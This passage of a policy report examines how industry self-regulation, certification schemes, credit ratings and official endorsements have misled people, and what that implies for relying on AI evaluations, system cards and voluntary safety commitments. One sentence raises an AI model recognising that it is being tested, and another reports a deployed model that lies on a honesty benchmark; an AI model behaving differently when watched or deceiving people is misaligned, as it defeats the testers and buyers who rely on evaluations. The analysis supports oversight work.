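The American chemical industry set up Responsible Care, a purely private scheme, in 1989, after accidents such as the one that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, had damaged its reputation. The industry's trade association required all members to adopt more than 100 management practices but let each company set its own targets for reducing pollution, much as AI developers set their own danger thresholds.

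King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions reports that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, had to file with the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared every plant with others of its size and type.

Members polluted more than comparable firms. Members also improved more slowly after the scheme began, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster.

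Some of these firms may have joined because membership could help them argue after an accident that they had followed accepted practice. But large and well-known firms were also more likely to join, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. King and Lenox acknowledge another innocent explanation, which is that members may have reported their emissions more fully and so looked dirtier than they were.

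Whatever their motives, members had little to fear from falling short. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for failing to meet the requirements.

Performance Track, by contrast, was fully official. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started it in 2000 to recognise plants that it called top environmental performers. To join, a plant needed a good compliance record, a system for managing its environmental impact, public outreach, and goals that went beyond the law. In return, it got public recognition and became a low priority for routine inspections. The second reward fits Spence's model poorly, because fewer inspections are worth most to a plant with something to hide.

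The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007) reports what auditors found when they examined a random sample of 40 members:

| What the auditors checked | Plants with data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Met every environmental goal after three years | 30 | 2 did |
| Had more compliance problems than their sector's average, on at least one measure | 35 | 13 did |
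| Released more toxic chemicals than their sector's average | 27 | 5 did |

The EPA replied that the goals were deliberately ambitious and that the 30 plants had met or exceeded half of them, which is a fair answer to the first row. The EPA also took the audit as confirmation that members led their peers, and most did beat their sector's average. But a few very dirty plants can raise an average so far that most plants fall below it, so beating the average is weak evidence of leadership.

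The inspector general cites a Harvard study by Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, who found that the EPA accepted applicants with better records than the ones it rejected. They did not find that members outperformed similar plants that had never applied; the difference was that members valued recognition more.

The EPA had never removed a member for poor compliance or high emissions. One plant in the programme had received seven formal enforcement actions in five years, and its record included a $265 million corporate enforcement case. People living near that plant could truthfully be told that the government had recognised it as an environmental leader.

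### Energy Star before and after independent tests

Energy Star is a US government label for products that use less energy than similar ones. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested the label by setting up four fake manufacturers and submitting 20 products that did not exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that all four companies became Energy Star partners. Fifteen of the products got the label, two did not, and three had received no answer when the investigation ended.

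One of the approved products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Energy Star approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. Two of the fake companies then received requests from real firms that wanted to buy their products because the companies were listed as Energy Star partners. GAO says this clearly shows how heavily consumers rely on the brand, but two requests are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. They are still direct evidence of companies acting on an official listing with no scrutiny behind it, which researchers rarely get to observe.

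The investigation shows that a dishonest manufacturer could easily get the label, but it doesn't show that many manufacturers did so. Unlike the studies of TRUSTe and Responsible Care, it did not compare real members with real outsiders. It also didn't test what happened after products went on sale, when competitors sometimes caught each other cheating.

Only 4 of the 20 products needed independent verification, and that requirement stopped two of them. In both cases, Energy Star had chosen the firm that had to verify the product. AI developers, by contrast, mostly choose their own evaluators.

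Independent certification became a general requirement for the Energy Star label on January 1, 2011, according to GAO's follow-up report *Energy Star*. A recognised laboratory must now test products before they get the label. Certification bodies also test products already on sale. The EPA nominates up to half of the products they test, and the certification bodies choose the rest at random, according to EPA's *Verification Testing Roles and Responsibilities*. In 2023 the certification bodies tested 1,218 models, and the EPA disqualified 74, or about 6% (EPA 2024).

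The EPA's efficiency label is the clearest case here of a scheme that separates good products from bad. The maker of an efficient refrigerator only has to have it tested in a laboratory, while the maker of a wasteful one has to redesign it first. A manufacturer that cheats after earning the label still risks losing it. The EPA does not report how many unlabelled products would have passed, so the 94% compliance rate is not enough to tell exactly how much better labelled products are. But the standard is usually 10% to 25% above the legal minimum, so a legal product can still fail.

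Governments could copy the random tests and public disqualifications for AI, but the standard would be harder to copy. A refrigerator's energy use is a single number, and laboratories agree on how to measure it. Even so, GAO notes that some manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate the results. An AI model that recognizes signs that it is being tested poses a similar problem, which testers may find harder to detect.

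### What official ties show about AI companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the Biden administration's commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers independently scored each company, using what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

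The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. So a reader could not tell from a signature alone whether a company had published evidence of keeping most of its promises or hardly any. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, so they can't show whether those companies did better than other developers.

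The weakest area was security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The results section gives 22.9%, but 17% fits the individual company scores.) The researchers counted only public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, since a careful company might keep some of its security measures secret. Scores can also be too high. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they didn't make any.

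The seven original signatories scored 69% on average, while the eight that joined two months later scored 45%. This resembles what happened at TRUSTe, where reputable early members made the seal attractive to weaker ones. But the commitments were a poor fit for some of the later companies, and several mostly didn't develop their own models, so their low scores don't show that they joined to look safer than they were.

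Two of the indicators directly concern official ties. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute had set up, which earned each a point for joining an information-sharing forum. Membership therefore could not distinguish the best companies from the worst. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used the consortium to share non-public information with the government.

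Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the institute test their models, and they had the two highest scores. This result is partly circular because the agreement itself counted as one indicator. Without that indicator, Anthropic would have tied with Google. The result suggests that in 2024 the companies willing to let the government test their models were also among the most open with the public, though not necessarily the safest.

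Testing agreements probably reveal less about safety now that five developers have them. A developer with something to hide risks only slightly more by joining than a careful one does, because the American tests have no published pass mark and the results usually stay secret. Refusing the tests doesn't protect a developer from government action either, since it was a report by Amazon's researchers that led to the withdrawal of Fable 5. Joining would be a stronger signal if officials published their findings on every model, including the bad results.

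### Scores for safety frameworks

The quality of safety frameworks varies too. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how developers find, measure and reduce risks, and how they decide who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

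These are low scores by a demanding standard. AI companies have had only a few years to develop methods that aviation built up over decades, and some AI risks are hard to measure. But a framework that matched the best company on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a framework would score 75% and the median was 20%. Governance includes making an executive clearly responsible for risk and having internal auditors check the work, as other industries have long done. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

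The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a developer may be more careful than its thin framework suggests, or may ignore a thorough one. They also go out of date when a company rewrites its policy, as Anthropic did two months later. Even so, they show that publishing a framework after a government asks for one reveals little about what the framework contains.

### When verification misleads

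Researchers are working on cryptographic and statistical methods for verifying developers' statements, which may be unreliable. These methods would let a company prove a specific claim about its AI system without revealing trade secrets. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that the methods can undermine accountability. Researchers have to simplify a governance problem to make it computable, and Paris and colleagues argue that the existing methods rest on mistaken assumptions about what they can leave out. Dishonest developers could exploit the resulting loopholes, and people would then trust the process more than they should.

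In a hypothetical example, a developer proves cryptographically that its model refused 490 of 500 dangerous requests. The proof is flawless, but the developer picked the requests, and customers use the model with tools it didn't have in the test. An unsafe developer can pass this kind of check almost as easily as a safe one, so the label "verified" would be accurate but misleading.

This is a good argument against verifying only the claims that developers choose to make, but not against verification in general. False claims got through Energy Star because nobody checked them, and independent tests made the label more reliable. However, those tests measured what buyers wanted to know. Paris and colleagues want to reform verification by combining technical and non-technical methods, not abandon it.

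### Promises that developers can rewrite

Defenders of voluntary pledges can reply that even a weak public promise gives outsiders something to hold a developer to. The scores for the White House commitments support this argument, because Wang and colleagues needed public promises to grade companies against. Some scholars King and Lenox discuss similarly argue that embarrassment can discipline a company even without formal penalties.

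xAI's framework gave outsiders an unusually clear promise to check. According to Model Republic, which publishes work by the Midas Project, a group that campaigns on AI companies' conduct, xAI said in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Outsiders could spot the problem immediately because the promise contained a number, but the model still went on sale.

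Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards it had. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can make a developer's own test results less trustworthy, because an unwelcome result has such serious consequences for the developer.

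The defence of pledges is therefore partly right. Because the old policy was public, critics could see exactly what Anthropic had given up, and the company had to explain itself, but critics could not make it keep the promise. Even a careless developer can readily make a promise that it can withdraw when keeping it becomes burdensome, so making one is weak evidence that a developer is careful. A customer who knew only that Anthropic had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 would not have learned of the change.

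A law that makes developers follow their published frameworks should help if the penalty is large enough to deter violations. In the easy-scheme example, even if the unsafe developer were certain to be fined $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, its cost would rise only from $2 million to $3 million, well below its $10 million gain. Developers can also choose what to promise in the document that the law covers. Model Republic reports that shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner framework to comply with it. This framework defined levels of risk but did not bind the company to particular safeguards. Anthropic's more detailed promises stayed in its voluntary policy, which it rewrote in February.

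## Reliance by companies that build on AI models

Organisations that build on AI models can protect themselves in ways that most of the public can't. They employ people who can test a model, they sign a contract with its developer or a vendor, and their legal duties to their own customers give them a reason to examine it closely. This suggests that they should rely less heavily on official endorsements than most of the public does.

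But they also have a motive for relying on endorsements that she lacks. If a model fails, someone has to explain to a board, a regulator or a court why the company chose it, and it helps to say that a government institute had tested it. If the firm with the tool for pharmacists judges the government's test correctly, it knows that spending $20,000 on its own tests would prevent about $58,000 of harm on average. But if patients would suffer most of that harm, and pointing to the government's test would limit the firm's share to a fifth, testing would save the firm only $11,600 on average. That is less than the tests cost, so the firm skips them, and patients are as exposed as if the endorsement had misled it.

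### A hospital chooses a model

Suppose a hospital wants software that drafts discharge letters, including the list of medicines, from patients' records. A small vendor sells such a product, built on Claude Fable 5.2. At each stage of the purchase, the hospital could either check the product or accept a document instead.

| What the hospital needs to know | Its own test | Document that could replace the test | What the document leaves open |
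|---|---|---|---|
| Does the underlying model have dangerous faults? | Attack the model's safeguards | The system card, with news of UK AISI's test | Whether the vendor's product behaves like the tested model |
| Will patients' data stay private? | Try to break into a trial installation | An auditor's report on the vendor's security | Whether the letters are correct |
| Are the letters accurate? | Have pharmacists check 400 letters drafted from old records | The vendor's accuracy figure | Accuracy on this hospital's patients |
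| Does the product still work after an update? | Check a new sample of letters | The new model's system card | Whether the update affected the letters |

The hospital can sensibly use a document in the first two rows, because few hospitals could attack a model's safeguards as well as UK AISI can. But its pharmacists can check the letters' accuracy themselves, and no government institute will do this for them. If 1% of the letters contain a serious mistake, the pharmacists have a 98% chance of finding at least one among 400 letters. If a mistake occurs only once in 1,000 letters, that chance falls to 33%, so the hospital would still need other people's evidence about rare faults.

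An earlier kind of hospital AI shows the risk of relying on a vendor's figures instead of testing a model locally. Epic, a large American supplier of health record software, sold a model that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had already installed the model. Epic disputed the way the researchers had used it.

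### What buyers read and check

The best-known research on how model cards affect users comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards that were on the site in 2022. Only 17% had a section on the model's limitations, and 15% had one on evaluation. For an experiment, a Hugging Face employee then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The researchers compared downloads of these models in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with downloads of 92 similar models.

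Downloads of 16 of the models rose by 29%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. Downloads of the other 26 rose by 2.2%, about the same as their comparison group (2.4%). Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect on the 26. This explanation is weak because they posted the two batches only a week apart, so the holiday fell within the three weeks after both. The sample may have been too small to give a consistent result. Downloading a model is also very different from buying one, since a developer may download a model, test it and reject it.

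Model cards have become fuller since then. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that more than 90% included evaluation metrics and about 60% listed unsuitable uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had a card. But the number of safety and governance terms in a card explained less than 1% of the variation in downloads. Counting terms is a crude measure, since a card can mention "harmful content" without describing any test. The sample was also limited to models that were already popular. Still, if many users chose models for their safety documentation, the study should have found some relationship.

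The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, asks AI vendors to complete a FactSheet with 23 questions about their system, and lists the responses in a registry. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies for *Disclosure or Marketing?*. Most vendors explained reasonably well what their product was for, but 21 of the 39 FactSheets gave no performance results.

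Agencies wanted evidence that a system was good enough for their purposes, but vendors often saw the FactSheet as advertising. One vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. A registry listing is a modest official endorsement because a coalition of governments runs the registry, but the coalition's reviewers mainly check FactSheets for completeness rather than accuracy.

When the FactSheets contained too little information, agencies often fell back on certificates such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data. A SOC 2 report is a reasonable way to judge a vendor's security, but it doesn't show a housing department whether a chatbot will answer tenants' questions correctly. An agency that relies on it alone makes much the same mistake as the accounting students who saw the WebTrust seal.

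Vendors could not always have filled the gaps, because many build on another company's model and have no access to information about its training. A city may therefore rely on a vendor that relies on a developer's system card, which may mention a government test. The city, the vendor and the developer could each believe that someone further up this chain had checked what matters to the city.

Kuehnert and colleagues also describe more careful uses of the FactSheets. Some agencies treated a FactSheet as a reason to ask more questions, and one accepted an imperfect answer and then worked with the vendor to improve the system. An agency that asks for a document therefore does not necessarily rely on it. However, the interviewees all had some connection with FactSheets, so they may have thought harder about documentation than most buyers do.

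Someone can also value a label while distrusting it. A start-up's chief executive told Fischer and colleagues that once you know the label "you don't even have to read" the sources behind it, but he doubted that he could rely on such a label and said he would rather test models himself. His answers suggest that buyers may use a label to draw up a shortlist and then choose from it with their own tests, which would be sensible.

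Hospitals provide some of the best figures on how often buyers test AI models themselves. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025). Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with healthy finances were more likely to have done so. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI within their health record system by 2024.

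These figures don't show that endorsements made the other hospitals skip the checks, since many may have lacked the staff. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European interview study, argues that clinicians need to check AI systems themselves because they can't rely on labels, but that they lack the training, the time and the information from manufacturers. Buyers who lack all three will rely on documents whether or not a government has endorsed them.

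There is less evidence about government testing. Raconteur, a British business publication, suggests that buyers "may initially" have looked to UK AISI for reassurance about which models had been through a government-led evaluation, but it cites no survey or interviews. The article warns buyers to do their own checks, yet it also claims that UK AISI can provide a "trusted vendor" stamp, although the institute refuses to certify any system as safe. Some purchasing managers probably make the same mistake, since a business journalist made it in an article about the institute's limits.

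By contrast, another Raconteur article says banks, hospitals and other regulated organisations should stop delegating security to trusted vendors, because every model UK AISI had tested was vulnerable to jailbreaks. Official tests can therefore make buyers more careful, at least when the testers publish bad results.

No study seems to have tracked real purchases to compare buyers who knew about a government test with similar buyers who didn't. Researchers could start with public agencies, whose purchasing files are often open to records requests. These files might show which tests an agency planned, which it dropped and what reason it gave.

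### The model-card rule for health records

Since January 2025, the American government has required a kind of model card in hospitals. Health record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) must give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool that comes with it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, such as who paid for the tool, its known risks and how well it performed. Developers must also manage the tool's risks. A new rule abolishes both requirements on December 28, 2026.

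The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC acted because developers had told it that most clinical users did not engage with the information. This is some of the most direct testimony available on whether people read model cards, but it comes from companies that had to produce the information and wanted to stop.

Clinical users may also be the wrong people to ask. A nurse who sees a sepsis warning has to decide quickly whether to call a doctor, and won't stop to read about the training data. The committee that buys the software might read the same information once and reject the product. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association, which represents these buyers, asked ONC to keep the requirement. The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification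 Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports an objection from hospitals and clinicians that abolishing it would shift the work of vetting AI onto them. Their objection shows that they valued the information, but it doesn't show how often they used it.

Hospitals can still use their contracts to require the information. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their agreements, because many of the functions that the rule removes will now depend on contracts and market expectations. A large hospital group can probably insist on getting the information, but a small rural hospital may have to take what its supplier offers. The software will also keep ONC's certification, so a buyer who remembers the old rule could easily assume that the certificate still guarantees information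 about the AI.

### Federal purchasing

Governments also buy AI, and their choices can influence other buyers. In March 2026, CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the US government. The agreement supports USAi, a platform where federal employees can try AI models before their agency decides what to buy. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help develop methods for judging performance, security and functionality in employees' actual work.

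This could be more useful to a buyer than CAISI's usual tests for national security risks. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the centre will also choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing. A benefits office could learn whether a model summarises claims well. Private companies with similar work could also learn from the results if the agencies publish them.

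NIST promises methods and guidelines, not a list of approved models. But an official could take a model's presence on USAi as a sign that the government had vetted it, and a vendor could mention that presence to private customers. GSA says the goal is to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely, but those aims can conflict, for example when a thorough test would take another month. The agreement is evidence of a plan to help buyers test models, but neither agency's announcement yet reports any results that would show what buyers do.

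Federal purchasing rules also give model cards a role that doesn't depend on their quality. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, which tells agencies that buy large language models to ask for certain documents, including model or system cards. A developer that wants federal customers therefore needs a card, whether the purchasing officer reads it carefully or just records that it arrived.

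### Credit ratings and the regulatory licence

Credit ratings show what can happen when the law attaches benefits to a private opinion. Rating agencies such as Moody's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. From 1975, the SEC used ratings from agencies it recognised to set how much capital securities firms had to hold. Other American rules for banks, insurers and money market funds later used ratings too.

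The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) that these rules had turned ratings into "regulatory licences". Suppose an insurer must hold $1 of capital for every $100 of highly rated bonds, but $10 for every $100 of poorly rated ones. A high rating then frees $9 of the insurer's money, whether or not the rating is right. The insurer will pay more for the bond, so the borrower will pay for the rating, and the agency can do good business even if its ratings contain no new information. Partnoy thought this explained how agencies could prosper even though their ratings often lagged behind market prices.

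Investors may instead value ratings because they are informative. In 2003 the SEC recognised a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, which had already been publishing ratings, so the effect of recognition could be separated from the effect of the information in the ratings. Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan, in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010), found that bond yields moved in the direction of Dominion's ratings after the SEC recognised it. A Dominion rating one notch better than the other agencies' was associated with borrowing costs 0.39 percentage points lower.

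The effect was larger for bonds near the line between investment grade and speculative grade, where many of the rules changed. Partnoy's explanation fits this better than an ordinary effect of endorsement, in which investors would have taken the SEC's recognition as a sign that Dominion was good at its job.

The 2008 financial crisis showed how much harm such reliance could do. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Professional investors with money and their own analysts had bought these securities. Some trusted the ratings, while others mainly needed securities that their rules allowed them to hold, and it is hard to tell the two groups apart from their purchases.

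In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. Since 2013 national banks have had to judge for themselves whether a bond's issuer can pay, although they may still consult ratings. The three largest rating agencies still produce more than 90% of the ratings from SEC-registered agencies. Reliance on ratings continued after they lost their legal privilege because investment funds and private contracts often refer to them too, and because analysing thousands of bonds is expensive.

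AI evaluation resembles credit rating in that developers mostly choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. But a test by CAISI doesn't lower a bank's capital requirements or protect it from lawsuits. ONC's certification comes closer to a regulatory licence, because providers must use certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. Hospitals therefore have a strong reason to buy certified software even if the certificate contains no information about the AI inside.

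Legislators could create a stronger licence for AI. SB 813, a California bill that was proposed in 2025 but did not pass that year, would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their models. That protection might have persuaded careful developers to submit to demanding checks. But it would also have made certificates valuable even if the checks were easy, and developers could have looked for the most lenient certifier.

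### Certificates at Grenfell Tower

A fire in June 2017 at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in combustible panels and insulation. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) found systematic dishonesty by the companies that made and sold these products, and severe failings by the bodies that certified them.

The certificate for the panels shows how a real test can mislead people who depend on it. Builders could rivet the panels flat or fold them into box-shaped cassettes. Arconic, the manufacturer, knew from its own tests that the cassettes performed far worse in a fire, but concealed this from the British Board of Agrément, a private certifier. The board's 2008 certificate covered both forms, and the builders at Grenfell used cassettes. The inquiry also blamed the board for being too willing to accommodate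 the companies that paid it and for not following its own checking procedures.

The insulation's certificates came from a more official source, Local Authority Building Control, which represents councils' building inspectors. It certified two insulation products without taking basic steps to make sure the certificates were accurate. The inquiry held it partly responsible for the market's acceptance of those products on tall buildings. Designers and contractors could reasonably expect inspectors to accept a product that the inspectors' own organisation had certified, and the certification also gave inspectors a reason not to look further.

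The inquiry did not accept certificates as an excuse. It concluded that nobody involved in designing the outer wall or choosing its materials had met the standard of a reasonably competent person in their position, and that they had all thought someone else was responsible for the materials' safety. The council's building control department, which should have caught the problem, failed to ensure that the design complied with the regulations. Because so many people checked so little, it is hard to tell how much difference better certificates would have made at Grenfell.

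A deployer could make a similar mistake about which version of a product the testers examined. For instance, the vendor of the discharge letters might add tools that the model did not have when UK AISI tested it. AI products also pass through a long chain of firms. Nobody has shown that an AI developer hid dangerous test results from its evaluators, as Arconic did, but an evaluator who sees only what the developer chooses to share would have trouble noticing if one did.

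The largest difference is that AI buyers can more easily test what they buy. The British fire test for this kind of wall needs a rig about 8 metres tall, so an architect can't easily repeat it. The hospital can have a few pharmacists check 400 discharge letters in a week or two. This makes a deployer's reliance on a certificate harder to excuse, at least for common faults. For rare or hidden faults, such as a weakness that only a skilled attacker would find, the hospital is in much the same position as the architect.

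The inquiry recommended that a single construction regulator issue certificates and include in each one the test results behind it. Manufacturers would have to give the regulator the product's full testing history. The equivalent for AI would be to show evaluators a developer's failed tests as well as its successful ones, and to show buyers which configuration passed.

### Who pays when a model fails

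Liability can encourage or discourage reliance, depending on whether a deployer is liable only if it was careless or whenever its product causes harm. A firm accused of negligence can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. A system card and a government test would help it show this, especially if competitors relied on the same documents. This gives firms another reason to rely on the documents their competitors use.

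Following industry practice would not be a complete defence for a company that builds on AI models. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The industry had not generally adopted radios, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to take precautions. A court could similarly find that a firm selling advice on drug doses should have tested that advice, whatever other firms did. Regulators can impose the same duty directly. American banking agencies said in 2023 guidance that a bank remains responsible for activities it hands to outside suppliers.

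Contracts often leave the deployer with most of the risk. Developers commonly supply their models "as is" and limit their liability, so the pharmacists' firm could lose far more than it could recover. The firm therefore has good reason to test the model, unless it expects to pass the losses on to its customers.

The European Union's new product liability rules should make documents less useful as a defense. They treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the pharmacists' firm sold its tool in Europe and a defect injured a patient, the firm could not avoid liability by showing that it had read the system card. In the example at the start of this section, the firm would bear the whole expected loss of $58,000, so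 it would choose to test.

The rules cover injuries, damage to private property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses. A small business that lost money because a bank's AI wrongly refused it a loan would have to rely on other laws.

Lawmakers could also make evaluators liable for careless work, but the history of credit ratings is a reason for caution. The Dodd-Frank Act exposed rating agencies to greater liability when borrowers quoted their ratings in official offer documents, so the agencies refused to let borrowers quote them. Ford's finance company then could not sell bonds backed by car loans, because SEC rules required the offer documents to include ratings. The SEC waived the requirement within days. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that after the Act, agencies issued lower ratings and more false warnings without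 becoming more accurate. Evaluators who feared lawsuits over AI might similarly publish less, or write reports too cautious to help anyone choose a model.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that want to build the models into their own systems. The documentation must help these companies understand the model's capabilities and limits and meet their own legal duties. Developers who sign the Code of Practice promise to answer requests for more information, normally within 14 days. These measures should help vendors like those who told Kuehnert and colleagues that they couldn't answer questions about the models they used. However, the documentation requirement generally exempts free, open-source models unless they are among the most capable.

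The Act's minimum list for this documentation includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the largest input it can handle and information about its training data, but not test results. Developers of the most capable models must record detailed evaluation results for the EU AI Office, but they don't have to share them with the firms that build on those models. A European vendor of discharge-letter software is therefore entitled to know how long a patient record the model can read, but must rely on its own tests and whatever the developer chooses to publish for evidence of how often the model makes mistakes.
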